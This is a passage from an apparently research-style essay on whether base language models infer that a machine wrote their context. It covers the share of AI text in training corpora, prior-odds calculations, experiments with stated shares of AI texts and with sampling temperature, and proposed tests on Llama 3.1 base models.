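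A pretraining corpus can contain more or less machine text than the web does, because developers filter pages for quality, add books and code, and often include crawls from before ChatGPT. The share also depends on which sites they choose. Visokay and colleagues put it at 11.6% on the domains most central in the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central. The 24% figure is also a share of pages, not tokens, so it is only a rough guide to what a new base model is trained on.

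### What a larger share does to the inference

A base model learns how common each kind of document is, so its prior probability that a machine wrote a given document is roughly the share of machine text in its training corpus. A larger share also increases the benefit of recognising such text during training. The table uses two invented numbers from earlier sections. Each token of machine text supplies 0.05 nats of evidence about its author, and recognising the author lowers the loss on that text by 0.05 nats per token.

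| Share of machine text in the corpus | Log prior odds | Tokens needed for even odds | Average loss saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | 230 | 0.0000005 nats |
| 1% | −4.6 | 92 | 0.0005 nats |
| 10% | −2.2 | 44 | 0.005 nats |
| 24% | −1.2 | 23 | 0.012 nats |

The prior rises by 10.4 nats between the first row and the last, which is more than either gain that janus measured between davinci-002 and GPT-4 base. If training corpora have changed by a similar amount since 2020, a small base model trained today might infer that a machine wrote its context sooner than a much larger model from 2021 would, and comparing the two would reveal little about the effect of model size.

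The prior that a language model wrote the text also depends on the kind of document. It differs by about 1.1 nats between the most and least central domains, so the prior should be higher for a prompt that reads like a small business's web page than for one that reads like an encyclopaedia entry. For a prompt that clearly dates from 2015, the prior probability should be close to zero.

A higher prior on machine authorship changes what counts as evidence that a model notices its own text. A calibrated model with a 1% prior can end up 90% sure of a machine author in at most about 1.1% of its uncurated samples, while with a 24% prior the limit is about 27%. A model with the 24% prior would write about a quarter of its documents in a chatbot's style, because such documents read that way in its corpus. It would then correctly infer that a machine wrote them, without having noticed any mistake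 or drift in its own writing. Experiments on recent base models therefore need to measure the probability the model assigns to a machine author at the end of the prompt as well as at the end of the text.

Training on more machine text could even make a base model worse at recognising its own output. Most machine text on the web comes from chat models, whose prose differs from a base model's. The abstract that FlowingData quotes links the growth of AI text to less variety in meaning and a more positive tone. A base model that has learned to expect machine text to be uniform and cheerful may infer that a human wrote its own gloomy, rambling story.

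janus has argued that public samples of GPT text, and discussion of habits such as looping and making things up, make it likelier that later models will "pass the mirror test" by inferring that they are a GPT. That depends on the later model having the same habits, as GPT-3 did with GPT-2's loops. Modern base models loop less, but they still make things up, so that habit is probably the more useful sign now.

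*Who's Behind the Text?* found that classifiers have difficulty applying what they learn from one model's prose to another's. Increasing the training data from 1,000 texts per source to the full set raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points on texts like those in training, but by 7.1 points in the hardest test of unfamiliar conditions. When the version of the source model changed, much of the improvement came from limiting the influence of any single token, because a few misleading tokens could otherwise determine the classification. A base model reading its own output faces a similar problem, since all the machine text it learned from came from other models.

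A base model can also wrongly attribute human writing to a language model. One user reported that a dialogue with GPT-4 base about his unpublished essay went badly off course, and that the model eventually wrote that he smelled like GPT-2. Surprised, he wondered whether base models associate his writing with language models because his name appears so often in their output on the subject.

### Stating the share of machine text in the prompt

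A prompt can also state the prior. When a text contains no evidence about whether a machine wrote it, an ideal reader's probability that a machine did equals that prior. If the prompt states that machines wrote half of all such texts, the log prior odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the probability is 50%. If it states 90%, the log prior odds are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the probability is 90%.

The same 2.20 nats apply to any other text. Suppose a text contains 1.5 nats of evidence for a human author, about as much as Laubrock's word counts supplied in a typical 25-word chat message. The 2.20 nats would then raise the reader's probability that a language model wrote it from 18% to 67%.

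Laubrock tried this with his six base models and their post-trained versions. He added a sentence to the authorship prompt saying that an AI had generated about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study. He then measured how far the log-odds of the answer "AI" moved between the 20% and 80% versions, where an ideal reader would move by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77 nats

The base models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats, or 6% to 51% of that amount. Five of the six post-trained models moved too far, by 3.67 to 10.93 nats. The sixth, the reasoning version of OLMo 3, moved by 1.21 nats, about as much as its base model.

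If the models used the same fraction of the shift in the example above, where the right answer is 90%, the base models would go from 50% to between 54% and 75%. The five post-trained models that overreacted would end between 95% and 99.98%.

The wording affected the size of the errors more than their pattern. Laubrock repeated the test on three of the families with a sentence that gave the human share first. The base models again moved too little, falling short by 0.16 to 1.35 nats. The post-trained version of the smaller Gemma 3 still moved too far, but overshot by 5.61 nats instead of 10.65.

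Base models may have good reason to discount the sentence, because to a model that only continues documents, it is a claim by an unknown writer who could be wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the stated share is right and otherwise expects an even split. The reader's effective prior is then 35% when the stated share is 20%, and 65% when it is 80%. The log-odds differ by 1.24 nats between the two cases, near the top of the range for base models. Laubrock also treats 2.77 nats as a reference point, not as a standard that every sensible judge must meet.

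A small shift in nats can still be a large response for base models, because their log-odds varied little from text to text. Among texts with the same kind of author, the standard deviation was 0.21 to 0.53 nats, compared with 0.61 to 2.89 nats after post-training. The stated share moved the base models' log-odds by 0.9 to 3.3 of their own standard deviations, so one sentence about the study changed their answers about as much as the choice of text did, and in some models far more.

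If small base models respond this strongly to a claim in the prompt, and their answers hardly distinguish human from machine text, a mention of AI in the opening may explain the talk of machine authorship that base-model users report better than anything in the model's own writing does. Results from the story and question frames in Šekrst's experiments also suggest this. But stating a share of texts is an unusual cue, and Laubrock tested it only on models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

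### Temperature as a cue

A user can also give the model a cue by changing the temperature. Asvin G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue passages of web text at several temperatures, with 20 continuations at each, and recorded the entropy of its predictions at each position. As the text went on, entropy stayed about flat at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature.

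The surprise equation from the previous section explains the pattern. In the three-token example, tokens drawn at temperature 0.5 are on average 24% less surprising than the model predicts. If the sensitivity *a* is 0.2, as in the earlier invented example, each token lowers the entropy of the next prediction by about 5%, and the reductions accumulate.

Entropy stayed flat at temperature 1, which fits the earlier derivation that the probability a calibrated model assigns to a machine author shouldn't grow on average. This is weak evidence because entropy doesn't measure that probability. High-temperature text is also unlike human writing and could reveal a machine author, yet it raised entropy.

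Twenty continuations are also too few to detect rare cases reliably. With a 1% prior, the model could end up nearly certain of a machine author in at most 1.1% of samples. Even at that rate, a set of 20 would contain such a sample only about 20% of the time, and one such sample would hardly change the set's average.

Researchers could separate predictability from authorship by giving a base model its own low-temperature text and human text that is equally predictable to the model. They would then use the adapted quotation frame proposed earlier to measure the probability the model assigns to a machine author after each text. If the two probabilities were about the same, the fall in entropy would reflect predictability alone. The results would also help interpret reports from Loom users who sampled below temperature 1.

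### Combinations that nobody has tested

The table lists the cues researchers have tried on base models of different sizes. None of these experiments measured whether a model infers from its own writing that the author is a machine.

| Cue | Base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters | Base models with 70 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts | Laubrock: answers move 6% to 51% as far as an ideal reader's | Not tested |
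| Low or high sampling temperature | Not tested | Asvin G. and Lindsey: entropy changes in one model |
| More or less text about AI in the corpus | Tice and colleagues: alignment changes, authorship not measured | Not tested |
| A note that a language model wrote the text | Not tested | Not tested |

The stated share and the temperature are the easiest to test at several model sizes. Meta released Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters together, so differences in training data should matter much less than they do between GPT-3 and GPT-4 base. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that larger instruct models show a bigger entropy advantage on their own text, but nobody appears to have repeated the temperature experiment across base models of different sizes.

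No experiment published through 2026 appears to have varied an explicit note such as "The following was generated by a language model" in prompts to base models. Such an experiment would show how a model writes when it treats a machine as the author, which researchers could compare with how it writes without the note. It wouldn't show whether the model can detect machine text by itself, since the note supplies the answer.

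To test whether a base model comes to infer a machine author as it writes, researchers could have it continue a human-written opening for a few thousand tokens at temperature 1 and record its predictions at each position. They would then have the model read the same text twice more, once with a note at the top saying that a language model wrote it and once with a note saying that a person did. If the model does make this inference, its predictions without a note should gradually move away from those under the human note and towards those under the machine note. Repeating the procedure with the original human continuation would show how much of that movement any long text produces.

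This measure works only if the notes change the model's predictions. Laubrock's base models made limited use of a stated share, so a small model might write almost the same text under either note. Running the experiment on all three Llama 3.1 base models would show whether the note affects larger models' predictions more, and whether their own writing moves their predictions closer to those they make under the note.
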